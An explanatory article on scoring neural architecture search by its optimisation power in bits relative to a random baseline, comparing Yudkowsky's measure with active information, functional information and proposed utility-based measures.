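# Measuring the optimisation power of automated architecture search

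## What does an automated architecture search do, and why measure it against chance?

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a neural network's structure, which a human designer would otherwise make. A NAS program tries many designs and returns the best one it finds, and papers in the field mostly report that network's accuracy. Optimisation power is a score that is higher when a randomly picked design would be less likely to do as well. It goes back to *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Applied to NAS, it might show how much the search itself contributed to a good network, which accuracy does not show.

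### Architectures and weights

A neural network is a graph of numerical operations that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". The numbers inside those operations are the weights. A training algorithm starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The architecture is the structure the network needs before training can begin: how many layers it has, which operation each layer performs and how the layers connect.

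Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, class the architecture as a hyperparameter, a setting that stays fixed during training, like the size of each training step. The choice matters because a deeper or wider network can represent more complicated patterns, but it can also memorise chance details of its training examples and then do worse on new data. Designers traditionally chose the architecture by intuition and trial and error.

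*Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) dates attempts to automate architecture design to at least the late 1980s. The field stayed small until 2017, when Zoph and Le published a search that used 800 graphics processors for two weeks. It was large by mid-2023, when *Systematic review on neural architecture search* (Salmani Pour Avval, Eskue and colleagues, 2025) found 3,508 records from 2017 onwards in five digital libraries, including duplicates.

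### The parts of a search

Surveys usually divide NAS into three components, and recent papers such as *NAS-Driven Hardware Accelerator Exploration for Edge AI and Quantization Effects* (2026) keep this division. The search space is the set of designs the search can propose. The search strategy is the rule for choosing which design to try next. Performance estimation is the method of judging a candidate, either by training it fully or by using an approximation that takes less compute.

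Search spaces grow quickly as choices are added. The toy space in *Neural Architecture Search by Learning a Hierarchical Search Space* (Javan Roshtkhari, Toews and Pedersoli, 2025) has three positions with two possible operations at each, which gives 2³ = 8 architectures. NAS-Bench-201, a widely used research space, has four nodes and therefore six possible connections, each with five options, including "no connection". That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, the figure in *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning* (2025). White and colleagues count only 6,466 of them as unique, because different wirings can amount to the same network.

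In NAS-Bench-201, as in most popular spaces, the search designs only a small building block called a cell, and copies of the cell fill an outer skeleton that a human has already fixed. Even with only a cell to design, the space used by DARTS (Differentiable Architecture Search, a 2019 method whose space many later papers reuse) holds about 10¹⁸ architectures, and the earlier NASNet space holds about 10³⁵. The design of the space strongly affects the outcome. Good networks are easy to find in a small space of hand-picked choices, while a large space of primitive parts takes longer to search but leaves more room for new designs.

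In each round of a search, the program picks a design from the space, trains the corresponding network on the training data, and measures its accuracy on validation data, a separate set of examples not used in training. Without this separation, a network that had merely memorised its examples would win. The search strategy uses the measured accuracy to help choose the next design. The program repeats the round until its budget of time or computation runs out. Researchers then usually retrain the winning design from scratch and report its accuracy on a third set, the test data.

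White and colleagues define the task as finding, within a budget t, the architecture a in a search space A that minimises L_val(w(a), a), given a dataset and a training pipeline. Here w(a) stands for the weights that minimise L_train(w, a), and L_val and L_train are the errors on validation and training data. Each candidate architecture therefore needs its own inner optimisation, a full training run, which is why NAS takes so much compute.

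The main search strategies are:

- Random search draws designs independently from a fixed distribution, tests each, and keeps the best. No result influences a later draw.
- Evolution keeps a population of tested designs, makes new ones by altering or combining the good ones, and discards the oldest or the worst.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second network, the controller, which puts a design together piece by piece and receives the validation accuracy as its reward.
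- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next design, balancing high predictions against unexplored regions.
- Local search tests every neighbour of the best design found so far, where a neighbour typically differs by one operation or one connection.
- Gradient-based search with weight sharing, as in DARTS, places all candidate operations on every connection at once, mixes them in adjustable proportions, tunes the proportions by gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the error), and finally keeps the strongest operation on each connection.

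Weight sharing means training one large network, often called a supernet, whose parts supply approximate weights for all candidate architectures, so the candidates don't have to be trained separately. This saves a great deal of compute, because the compute needed to train the supernet grows only in proportion to the number of candidate operations, while the number of networks inside it grows exponentially. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, put the compute needed for such methods at roughly one full training run, compared with thousands of GPU-days for the first generation of NAS.

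Sharing weights makes judgements of architectures less accurate, because weights that suit one architecture can harm another that shares them. Javan Roshtkhari and colleagues call this effect interference. The method works only if the supernet ranks architectures in about the same order as separate training would, and White and colleagues list studies that disagree about whether it does. They also note that the three-part division breaks down for weight-sharing methods, which don't fully separate choosing architectures from judging them. DARTS, for instance, has no sequence of separate trials to count, so it is hard to compare with another search at an equal number of trials.

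The strategies have gone in and out of fashion. In 2022 White and colleagues described reinforcement learning as no longer prominent, after it had lost direct comparisons with evolution and Bayesian optimisation. Salmani Pour Avval and colleagues later saw it regaining its position as methods arrived that could judge candidates with less computation. In their 2026 survey, Shukla and colleagues describe a field that has moved beyond small image classifiers to large language models and multimodal models. The newer tools they list include zero-cost proxies, which are formulas that score a network before any training (often in less than five seconds), and searches in which a language model guides the choice of designs. They also find that methods built on the theory of nested optimisation generally beat those that sample designs and test them. They work on nested-optimisation methods themselves,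 so the ranking deserves some caution.

### Why the final accuracy is not enough

Suppose a paper reports that its search found a network with 97.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. This accuracy may not mean the search worked well, because many other things also affect it.

The space may be full of good networks. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, drew 214 architectures at random from the DARTS space and trained each one fully on CIFAR-10. Their mean accuracy was 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 96.18% to 97.56%. A program that picked one design at random from this space would therefore usually land within half a point of the impressive figure. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random search did far better in one space than in another, despite having fewer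 trials. On an image task called CIFARTile, it reached an error of 11.28% with 160 trials in the first space, but only 69.10% with 1,000 trials in the second.

A search may also find a good architecture simply because it evaluates many candidates. White and colleagues point out that random search with k evaluations will, in expectation, find an architecture in about the top 100/k per cent of the space. A thousand random draws therefore reach roughly the top 0.1%, whatever the space contains. The size of the space is no obstacle, since the top 0.1% of 10¹⁸ designs still includes 10¹⁵ of them. A search strategy that also uses a thousand evaluations has to do better than the top 0.1% to show that it improves on chance.

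Accuracy also depends on the training recipe, which to NAS researchers means everything about how the final network gets its weights, including how long training lasts, how the program distorts the images to add variety, and various other tricks. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space under a range of recipes, from the plainest to the most elaborate. Accuracy varied by more than 3 percentage points depending on the recipe, while the largest gain over randomly drawn architectures on CIFAR-10 in their tests of eight published NAS methods was 0.69 points. With the best recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15% without any search, a quarter of a point below the state of the art at the time.

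Differences this small are also hard to distinguish from seed noise, the variation in one architecture's measured accuracy between training runs that differ only in their random numbers. The seed is the value that fixes those numbers, which set the starting weights, among other things. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures with each of two seeds. Accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.39 at most. The two accuracy rankings agreed only loosely, with a Kendall tau of 0.48 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones), so about a quarter of all pairs of architectures swapped places between seeds. A paper that reports the single best network from a single run may therefore largely be reporting a lucky seed. Ten of the twelve NAS papers that Li and Talwalkar examined reported only the best architecture found.

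Researchers responded to these problems with tabular benchmarks, datasets that record the accuracy of every architecture in a small search space after training. The earliest, NAS-Bench-101, covers 423,624 architectures, each trained three times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. A search on such a benchmark looks up the accuracy of each design it proposes instead of training it, so a researcher can repeat the search hundreds of times on an ordinary processor to average out luck. Everyone uses the same search space and training recipe. The table also gives the rank of every design, so researchers can count exactly how many architectures are better than the one a search returned.

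### Chance as the standard of comparison

We could use that count to score the search. Suppose a program working on NAS-Bench-201 returns the design that ranks 15th out of 15,625. A uniform random draw would do at least as well about once in a thousand tries. *Measuring Optimization Power* converts that probability to bits by taking its negative base-2 logarithm, which gives a score of about ten here. The question is whether a search result can be scored this way, and whether two searches can be fairly compared by their scores.

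A score based on a network's rank within its search space may be comparable across training recipes, spaces and tasks. If a better training recipe raises every network's accuracy by the same amount, the ranks and the score stay the same. An accuracy of 97.5% scores much higher in a space where almost no designs reach it than in one where half do. The score also has no unit, so in principle it applies equally to image accuracy and to errors in predicting text. It still depends on the search budget, because random search scores higher the longer it runs. A fair comparison therefore needs the score random search would get with the same number of trials. It also needs a definition of "random", because drawing uniformly from the 15,625 wirings in NAS-Bench-201 is different from drawing uniformly from its 6,466 unique networks.

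One group interested in the answer is researchers in agent foundations, a theoretical branch of AI safety that looks for mathematical descriptions of goal-directed systems. They want a general measure of optimisation that would apply to any process that pushes the world towards some outcomes over others. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) draws a comparison with Claude Shannon, whose theory of communication turned "information" from a vague word into a quantity in bits, and asks whether something similar could be done for optimisation. The matter is far from settled. In a forum thread titled *How to measure optimisation power*, the opening post asks whether a fully defined and agreed measure exists, and one reply dismisses Yudkowsky's proposal as "of little practical use". One practical difficulty is that counting the better solutions a search missed normally means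 testing them, which is the work the search was meant to avoid. A tabular benchmark is one of the rare cases where somebody has already done that testing.

The other group is NAS researchers, who have a more basic worry about whether their algorithms are searching at all. Li and Talwalkar complained in 2019 that new methods were seldom compared adequately with random search, and they found that a well-run random search did about as well as one leading method. Salmani Pour Avval and colleagues call random search the slowest of the strategies, while White and colleagues report that it does surprisingly well in highly engineered spaces and poorly in large, diverse ones. Yang and colleagues use random sampling, an easier baseline to beat because it is the average accuracy of randomly drawn architectures rather than the best of several draws. Both baselines compare a method with chance, but the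 results are in points of accuracy or error, and NAS papers do not appear to report results in bits.

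## How does the improbability of a result become a number of bits?

Yudkowsky (2008) first set out this measure of optimisation power in *Optimization* in September and developed it six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Besides the result itself, the calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best by the goals of the process that produced the result. It also needs a measure over the outcomes, which gives each one a weight. When the number of outcomes is finite, the simplest measure gives them all the same weight.

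With equal weights, you count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, including that outcome itself and any ties. Dividing by the total number of outcomes gives the tail fraction, and minus its base-2 logarithm is the optimisation power:

OP(x*) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x* ÷ number of all outcomes)

Suppose a process can produce any of eight states, numbered 0 to 7, and higher numbers are better. If it reaches state 6, two of the eight states are at least as good (6 and 7), so the tail fraction is 1/4 and the optimisation power is 2 bits. State 4 scores only 1 bit, because half of the states are at least as good. State 7 scores 3 bits, the maximum here, and state 0 scores 0 bits.

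Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because tail fractions soon become tiny. Someone shuffling a book's letters at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Each halving of the tail fraction adds one bit, so 20 bits means a tail fraction of about one in a million.

### A space of 1,024 architectures

The calculation is the same for a neural architecture search. Take a space of 1,024 architectures, small enough for somebody to train them all and rank them by accuracy. A search trains 50 of them and returns the one that ranks 4th in the whole space. Four designs are at least as good, so the tail fraction is 4/1,024 = 1/256, and the search scores 8 bits. Other ranks would score as follows:

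| Rank of the design returned | Tail fraction | Optimisation power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 2 | 1/512 | 9 bits |
| 4 | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| 64 | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| 512 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0 bits |

Moving from rank 4 to rank 2 adds one bit, and so does moving from rank 512 to rank 256, regardless of how much accuracy each step gains.

The 50 trainings do not appear in the formula either. A search that trained all 1,024 designs would score the full 10 bits, and a commenter on *Optimization* objects that exhaustive search would therefore usually be the best algorithm. To measure intelligence, which he defines as efficient optimisation, Yudkowsky suggests in the essay dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

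### What counts as chance

Giving every outcome the same weight amounts to assuming that chance would produce them all equally often. *Measuring Optimization Power* allows other baseline distributions, and describes the baseline as the probabilities that outcomes would have if there were no optimisation. If P₀ stands for these probabilities, the definition becomes

OP(x*) = −log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good as x*)

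The choice of P₀ changes the score. Suppose the 1,024 architectures come from a random generator that produces each of the four best designs with probability 1/2,048, half as often as uniform sampling would. The tail fraction of the 4th best design is then 4/2,048 = 1/512, and the same search result scores 9 bits instead of 8.

It isn't obvious what "no optimisation" means for an architecture, because without a NAS program an engineer would probably use a standard network, not a random one. Yudkowsky notes that people often judge a solution against a baseline that already includes some intelligence. A solution they find obvious seems probable, so it doesn't impress them, even if a random draw would almost never produce it. By that standard, a search that rediscovered a standard network would score close to zero. Yudkowsky considers this human sense of "impressiveness" more complicated, and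 thinks optimisation power should be defined first, without it.

The baseline also depends on how someone lists the options. *A universal score for optimizers* (levin, 2018), posted on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes the C-score, which uses the same formula but counts actions instead of outcomes. The tail fraction is then the probability that a bot picking actions at random does at least as well as the agent. levin wanted a score that would make it meaningful to say that AlphaZero is better at Go than the older computer Deep Blue was at chess. Alex Mennen replied that merging several very similar actions into one would change an agent's score, and levin agreed but had no solid fix.

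Duplicate entries can have a large effect on the score. If the four best entries in the list of 1,024 are four wirings of the same network, a search that returns any of them scores 8 bits. Merging the duplicates leaves 1,021 entries with a single best one, and the score rises to almost 10 bits even though the search has found the same network. I expect this to matter in practice because NAS-Bench-201 contains many such duplicates.

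### Searches whose results vary

Many search strategies use random numbers and return different designs on different runs. The score of one run may then be a matter of luck. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests keeping the original formula for the "pressure" exerted on one occasion, and defining the power of the optimiser as the expected value:

Expected OP = E[−log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good as the one returned)]

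where the average runs over the results that the optimiser produces. The commenter's example is a puzzle with eight states, six of which tie for worst. A solver that always leaves the puzzle in the second-best or the best state scores 2 or 3 bits each time. Three runs with scores of 2, 2 and 3 average 2.33 bits. But if the solver really reaches the best state in 9,999 runs out of 10,000, its expected score is just under 3, and the three runs were unlucky.

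The score for a set of runs depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the logarithm. Suppose a search of the 1,024 architectures returns the 4th best design in half of its runs and the 64th best in the other half. These results score 8 bits and 4 bits, so the average score is 6 bits. Averaging the tail fractions first gives (1/256 + 1/16)/2 = 17/512, which is only 4.9 bits. The average of the bits can never be lower than the bits of the average, because the negative logarithm is convex. Averaging the bits therefore gives a higher score to a search with a few excellent runs and many mediocre ones than averaging the fractions does.

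Uncertainty about the result does not add to optimisation power, even though an average of logarithms of probabilities looks like an entropy. If a process reaches state 7 or state 4 of the eight numbered states with equal probability, its expected score is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 bits. The rule for the entropy of a mixture would add one more bit for the uncertainty about which state comes up, giving 3 bits, the same score as reaching the best state every time.

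When outcomes are uncertain, *Optimization* scores plans instead of results. An observer can calculate the expected utility of the plan the optimiser chose, then ask how many possible plans would have been at least as good. This requires a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, whereas scoring results required only a ranking. It also requires the observer's own probabilities. If the optimiser predicts the world better than the observer does, the observer will underestimate its power.

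### Functional information in biology

Functional information, a measure from biology, has the same formula. Jack Szostak introduced it in 2003 to describe the complexity of molecules such as RNA by what they can do. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen, Griffin and colleagues, 2007) defines it as minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of all possible configurations that achieve at least a given degree of function. For an RNA strand, the degree of function could be how tightly it binds a target molecule.

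Their simplest example is a ten-letter message that reports a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible sequences, such as FIREONMAIN, would bring a fire engine quickly to roughly the right place. That fraction is about 7 in a trillion, or about 2⁻³⁷, which corresponds to 37 bits.

Avida, a simulated world of self-copying computer programs, allowed more systematic sampling. Among random programs of around a hundred instructions, roughly one in a thousand could perform at least one logical or arithmetic operation, so that ability has about 10 bits of functional information. Programs of four instructions or fewer could perform none of these operations, so the fraction is zero and the functional information is undefined.

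Hazen and colleagues also plotted performance against bits. They generated ten million random programs of 300 instructions and counted how many times each one performed a particular logical operation. The curve jumped between 48 and 49 executions and between 58 and 59, and both jumps reappeared whenever they repeated the experiment. They suggest that the programs belong to separate families, each with its own maximum, and that the curve jumps where a large family reaches its maximum. If architecture spaces have families of this kind, the same small gain in accuracy could correspond to a fraction of a bit at one accuracy level and several bits at another.

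In *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004) compared eleven RNA structures that bind GTP, a small molecule found in all cells. A structure that binds ten times more tightly takes about 10 more bits to specify, so it is about a thousand times rarer among random sequences.

As in NAS, calculating functional information exactly requires testing every possible configuration. Hazen and colleagues call this impossible with the technology of the time for the roughly 10¹⁴ random RNA strands in some experiments. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) still proposes functional information as the basic quantity for describing evolving systems, as mass or energy is in physical laws.

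The functional information of a configuration does not depend on how it was produced. An RNA strand that binds GTP tightly has the same number of bits whether a chemist selected it over many rounds or pulled it out of a random mixture at the first attempt. The same is true of optimisation power, despite its name, so an outcome reached by luck scores as high as an equally good one reached by optimisation.

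### A target fixed in advance

A different way to score a search is to fix a target before it starts and ask how much more likely the search is to hit it than chance. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, do this with three quantities. (Dembski is a prominent advocate of intelligent design, the claim that living things show the work of a designer, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.) Let p be the probability that random search hits the target, and q the probability that the search under study hits it. Then:

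- Endogenous information, −log₂ p, is the difficulty of the problem for random search.
- Exogenous information, −log₂ q, is the difficulty that remains for the search under study.
- Active information, log₂(q/p), is the difference between them.

Their example is a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9, and a thief who has eight tries. Eight different guesses among the 100,000 combinations succeed with probability 8/100,000, which gives 13.6 bits of endogenous information. If the thief learns that every digit is even, only 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations remain, the probability rises to 8/3,125, and the exogenous information is 8.61 bits. The hint therefore provides 5.00 bits of active information. It would provide the same amount with a single try, because the factor of eight in both probabilities cancels.

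Active information can be negative. Importance sampling, which means trying some options more often than others, contributes 1 bit if it doubles the probability of hitting a target from 1/8 to 1/4, but −1 bit if it favours the wrong options and halves the probability from 1/8 to 1/16. If a thief tries only odd digits on a lock whose digits are all even, the probability of opening it is zero and the active information is minus infinity.

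The difference from optimisation power is easiest to see in the space of 1,024 architectures. If the target is any of the four best designs, a single uniform draw hits it with probability 1/256.

| What happens | Optimisation power of the result | Active information for the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single uniform draw happens to return the 4th best design | 8 bits | 0 bits |
| A search that hits the target in half of its runs returns the 4th best | 8 bits | 7 bits |
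| A search returns the 5th best design on every run | 7.7 bits | minus infinity |

In the top row, the active information is zero because the search is itself a uniform draw, so it has no advantage over the uniform baseline even if its result is good. In the bottom row, an excellent and perfectly reliable search gets the worst possible score because it always just misses the target. Optimisation power can be calculated from one result and its rank. Active information requires a hit rate, which normally means running the search many times, and it depends only on whether each result hits the target.

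Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning*, connect active information to optimisation power. They write active information as log(P(A)/P₀(A)), where A is the set of outcomes at least as good as some reference outcome x₀. The reference can be a standard chosen beforehand or the result of an earlier search. In the second case, the formula scores a new search that is independent of the earlier one. If the search under study is certain to reach A, then P(A) = 1 and the active information is −log P₀(A), which in base 2 is the optimisation power of x₀. A researcher who sets x₀ to the result of a run and then credits that same run with −log₂ P₀(A) bits is therefore assuming that the search always does at least that well.

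They also cover the cases between no optimisation and perfect optimisation. They multiply the baseline probability of each outcome x by e^(θf(x)), where f(x) is how good the outcome is and θ is the strength of optimisation, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. At θ = 0 this gives the baseline, and the active information is zero. As θ grows, the active information rises steadily towards −log P₀(A). In the eight-state example, setting θ = ln 2 makes each state twice as likely as the one below it. States 6 and 7 then have a combined probability of 192/255, or about 75%, compared with 25% by chance. This gives 1.59 bits of active information out of a possible 2.

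### Adding bits across problems

A logarithmic score is useful partly because it can be added across problems. If a result is in the top quarter on one problem (2 bits) and in the top eighth on an unrelated problem (3 bits), random draws would do as well on both with probability 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits. This requires that the baseline draw the two outcomes independently, and that a pair of outcomes count as "at least as good" only when it is at least as good on both problems.

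levin noticed an odd consequence, which the post calls the repeated game paradox. An agent picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and receives that number as its payoff. The game lasts T rounds and the payoffs are summed. The agent picks 8 every time. The post gives the fractions, and taking logarithms gives the bits:

| Rounds | Sequences with at least the agent's total | C-score |
| --- | --- | --- |
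| 1 | 3 of 10 | 1.74 bits |
| 2 | 15 of 100 | 2.74 bits |
| 3 | 84 of 1,000 | 3.57 bits |
| 4 | 495 of 10,000 | 4.34 bits |

Four rounds score less than four times 1.74 bits because the payoffs are summed. A 10 followed by a 6 gives the same total as two 8s, although the 6 is worse than an 8. The score still rises with every round, even though the agent has learned only that 8 is a fairly good number. levin suspected that this was an artefact of how volumes grow with the number of dimensions.

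The same thing could happen in NAS, where many search spaces build a network from copies of one cell. Suppose a search picks the 4th best of 1,024 cells and uses it in three places. Counting over cells gives 8 bits. A baseline that drew three cells separately, and required each to be at least as good, would give 24 bits, even though the search made only one choice.

Vanessa Kosoy replied to levin by proposing a baseline of random programs, instead of random actions, for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The machine has to be prefix-free, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another, so that feeding it coin flips produces any given n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ. One program always picks 9. Its probability is fixed, and it beats the agent however long the game lasts, so the tail fraction can't fall below that probability. If the program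 were 30 bits long, for example, the agent could never score more than 30 bits.

Random actions are independent from one round to the next, so each repetition adds to the C-score as if it were a new achievement. A random program that picks a high number in one round is quite likely to do so in the next, so repetition adds few bits under Kosoy's baseline. I think this difference is the root of the paradox. Under Kosoy's baseline, bits still roughly add for problems that have nothing in common. However, the score depends on which universal machine you choose, and nobody can compute it exactly in general, since no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever finish.

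Whether a repetitive output should score few bits depends partly on what you want to measure. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the task of printing ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. That is more than the score for writing a pleasant song as an audio file of the same length, even though a few lines of code could print either string. Yudkowsky replied that the task only looks easy to people because the short program comes to mind quickly. For someone trying strings at random and learning only whether each one passed, it would be harder than writing the song.

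### Whether a high score is evidence of an optimiser

*Measuring Optimization Power* also claims that highly optimised results should be strong evidence of an optimiser, because its score measures how surprising a result would be without one. Another comment objects that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if chance alone is at work, and it leaves out how probable the result would be otherwise. Suppose you know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

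The correct comparison is the probability of the actual result given an optimiser, divided by its probability given chance. Suppose the 4th best of the 1,024 architectures comes from an unknown source. A uniform draw returns that design with probability 1/1,024. A search that is equally likely to return any of the eight best designs returns it with probability 1/8, so the result favours that search over chance by 128 to 1. A search that always returns the best design could not have produced it. The optimisation power is 8 bits whichever of the two searches is compared with chance.

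The commenter accepts that the original reasoning works if an optimiser is equally likely to exert any number of bits, but thinks this assumption should be stated. Active information handles this better because it includes a probability for each hypothesis. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer point out that active information is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio when all you know about the result is that it hit the target. You still need to know or estimate the search's hit rate.

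A further problem arises when the goal is unknown. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of one in 2³⁰, so if you decide afterwards that somebody wanted that sequence, every sequence scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky's answer is that supposing there is an optimiser is worthwhile only if a message describing its goal and power shortens the description of what happens by more than the message's own length. NAS researchers mostly avoid this problem because they choose the goal, usually validation accuracy, before the search begins. The problem would return if they ran a search first and then decided whether to rank the designs by accuracy, size or speed.

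Even a sound calculation of improbability is evidence only against the baseline it uses. *Optimization* makes this point about the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms would almost never produce a rabbit. That is true, but natural selection works differently, by keeping useful mutations and building on them. Similarly, a score of 8 bits makes it unlikely that a single uniform draw produced the 4th best architecture, but it is much weaker evidence against a search that keeps the best of fifty uniform draws.

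## Should the size of the improvement count, or only its rank?

Optimisation power depends only on rank, so going from the 4th best of the 1,024 architectures to the best adds 2 bits whether accuracy rises by 5 points or by 0.01. Seed noise would hide the smaller gain. *How to measure optimisation power* describes a more extreme case, in which a solution is ten thousand bits harder to find but only slightly better.

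### Two agents with the same score

Alex Mennen put this objection to levin with an example of two agents. Each has three actions and takes the second best. The first agent's actions are worth 0, 0.9 and 1, so it gets 0.9. The second's are worth 0, 0.1 and 1, so it gets 0.1. For each agent, two of the three actions are at least as good as the one taken, so both score log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. Mennen thought the first agent was intuitively the more successful optimiser.

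levin thought the two were equally good optimisers, even though the first got a better payoff. In a game without chance, the numbers 0, 0.9 and 1 only put the actions in order, and 0, 0.1 and 1 put them in the same order. Mennen answered that an agent that knew its payoffs exactly would have taken the best action, so an agent that misses it is probably working from estimates. A small error is enough to confuse 0.9 with 1, but only a large one could make 0.1 look better than 1. This fits NAS well, because search programs judge their candidates by noisy or approximate accuracies.

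Alex Altair, who writes on the theory of optimisation, has argued on both sides. Altair's early post *mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012) compares two optimisers that reach the same utility with the same baseline probability of doing better, and so get the same score in bits. If the second could have reached far higher utilities, the first seems more impressive, because the second missed more. If the second could instead have ended up with far lower utilities, it seems more impressive for avoiding them.

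By 2023, in the discussion under mattmacdermott's post, Altair had distinguished optimisation from agency and described optimisation as a system's state moving up an ordering. On this view, only agents need utility functions, because they choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose five states, A to E, are ranked from worst to best. One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. To choose between them, an agent needs to know how much better each outcome is than the others. Gradient descent makes no such choice, because it moves in whichever direction reduces the error. Natural selection doesn't either, since mutations arise at random and some die out.

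*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), a post that came out of the AI Safety Camp research programme, argues that comparing optimisers in most interesting environments requires numerical values, not just a ranking, because these environments are random for practical purposes. The post considers using bits of optimisation power as the values, but notes that optimising then amounts to maximising a reward.

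Expected optimisation power also does not depend on the size of the improvement, because averaging bits over runs gives every halving of the tail fraction the same weight. Suppose one search of the 1,024 architectures always returns the 4th best, for 8 bits. Another returns the best in half of its runs and the 64th best in the other half, for an average of 7 bits. If the best design has an accuracy of 97.0%, the 4th best 94.0% and the 64th best 93.8%, the second search has the higher average accuracy, 95.4% against 94.0%, but the lower score.

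### Putting utilities into the formula

Utilities are awkward to use in a score because they have no natural unit or zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function u. The function αu + β, for any positive α and any β, leads to the same choices. A score that changes when someone doubles all the utilities, or adds 100 to each, therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

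mattmacdermott (Matt MacDermott, writing with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel) tried to solve this by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. The resulting score replaces the tail fraction with a share of utility:

Score(x) = −log₂ (S(x) ÷ S)

Here S is the baseline's expected utility above the worst outcome, the sum of P₀(y) × (u(y) − u_worst) over all outcomes y. S(x) is the same sum, restricted to outcomes at least as good as x. The unit and zero of the utility scale both cancel out.

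According to the post, a second-best result out of three should score more when it is almost as good as the best, as in Mennen's example. But with a uniform baseline, the formula gives both of Mennen's agents zero bits, because the worst action contributes nothing to either sum and so the top two actions make up all of S. An agent that took the best action would score log₂ 1.9 = 0.93 bits when the second-best action is almost as good, but only log₂ 1.1 = 0.14 bits when the best action is further ahead.

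MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reject the measure for another reason, its sensitivity to the worst outcome. They say that adding an imaginary outcome with zero probability and a hugely negative utility can make the score arbitrarily low. In this formula, adding such an outcome moves the score towards the ordinary rank-based one instead. When the worst outcome is bad enough, all the others are almost equally good by comparison, so each one's share of utility approaches its probability. The scores of both of Mennen's agents then rise from 0 to 0.58 bits, and the sizes of their payoffs no longer matter.

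John Wentworth treats optimisation as data compression. An efficient code describes an outcome of probability Q(x) in about −log₂ Q(x) bits, so more probable outcomes get shorter descriptions. Wentworth converts utilities into these probabilities. In the base-2 version that mattmacdermott uses, Q(x) is proportional to 2 to the power u(x), so better outcomes have shorter descriptions. The average description length is then a constant minus the expected utility, so maximising expected utility minimises the average description length.

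Measuring description lengths in bits does not set a scale for optimisation, because each extra unit of utility saves exactly one bit, whatever that unit is. A gain of one percentage point in accuracy is worth 1 bit if utility is measured in percentage points, but a hundredth of a bit if it is measured as a fraction between 0 and 1. One commenter suggested that real systems may choose better options with higher probability rather than with certainty, which would make the scale of the utilities meaningful. The reply was that this might well be so, but that something would still have to set the scale.

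### Six requirements and what satisfies them

Three months after that first post, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down formally what they wanted from a measure. Their score compares the baseline distribution P₀ with P, the distribution of outcomes that the optimiser produces. For NAS, P would give the frequency with which a search returns each design over many runs. They set six requirements:

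1. Continuity: the score has no sudden jumps as P₀, P or u changes gradually.
2. Scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive constant leaves the score unchanged.
3. Translation: adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. Zero: the score is zero if P and P₀ have the same expected utility.
5. Monotonicity: a distribution with higher expected utility has a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: tossing a coin to decide which of two optimisers to use scores the average of their two scores, and the same holds for other odds.

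They add an informal seventh criterion, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. It should offer insights that are hard to get from utilities directly, as Shannon's information did for probabilities.

The zero and monotonicity requirements are enough to separate Mennen's two agents. The first agent would earn 0.63 on average by picking an action at random, so its 0.9 gets a positive score. The second would average 0.37, so its 0.1 gets a negative score.

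A commenter questioned these two requirements with the example of someone who wants to maximise expected income. Getting away with an armed robbery may earn less than a menial job, and the commenter asked why it should therefore take less optimisation power. The respondent agreed that a measure of difficulty was very reasonable, but suggested that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. Yudkowsky's measure would also score a robbery that earned less below the job, because it too ranks outcomes by preference.

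The main result, Proposition 1, is that a measure satisfies all six requirements only if it has the form

Score = k × (expected utility under P − expected utility under P₀)

where k is a positive factor that can depend on P₀ and u, but not on P.

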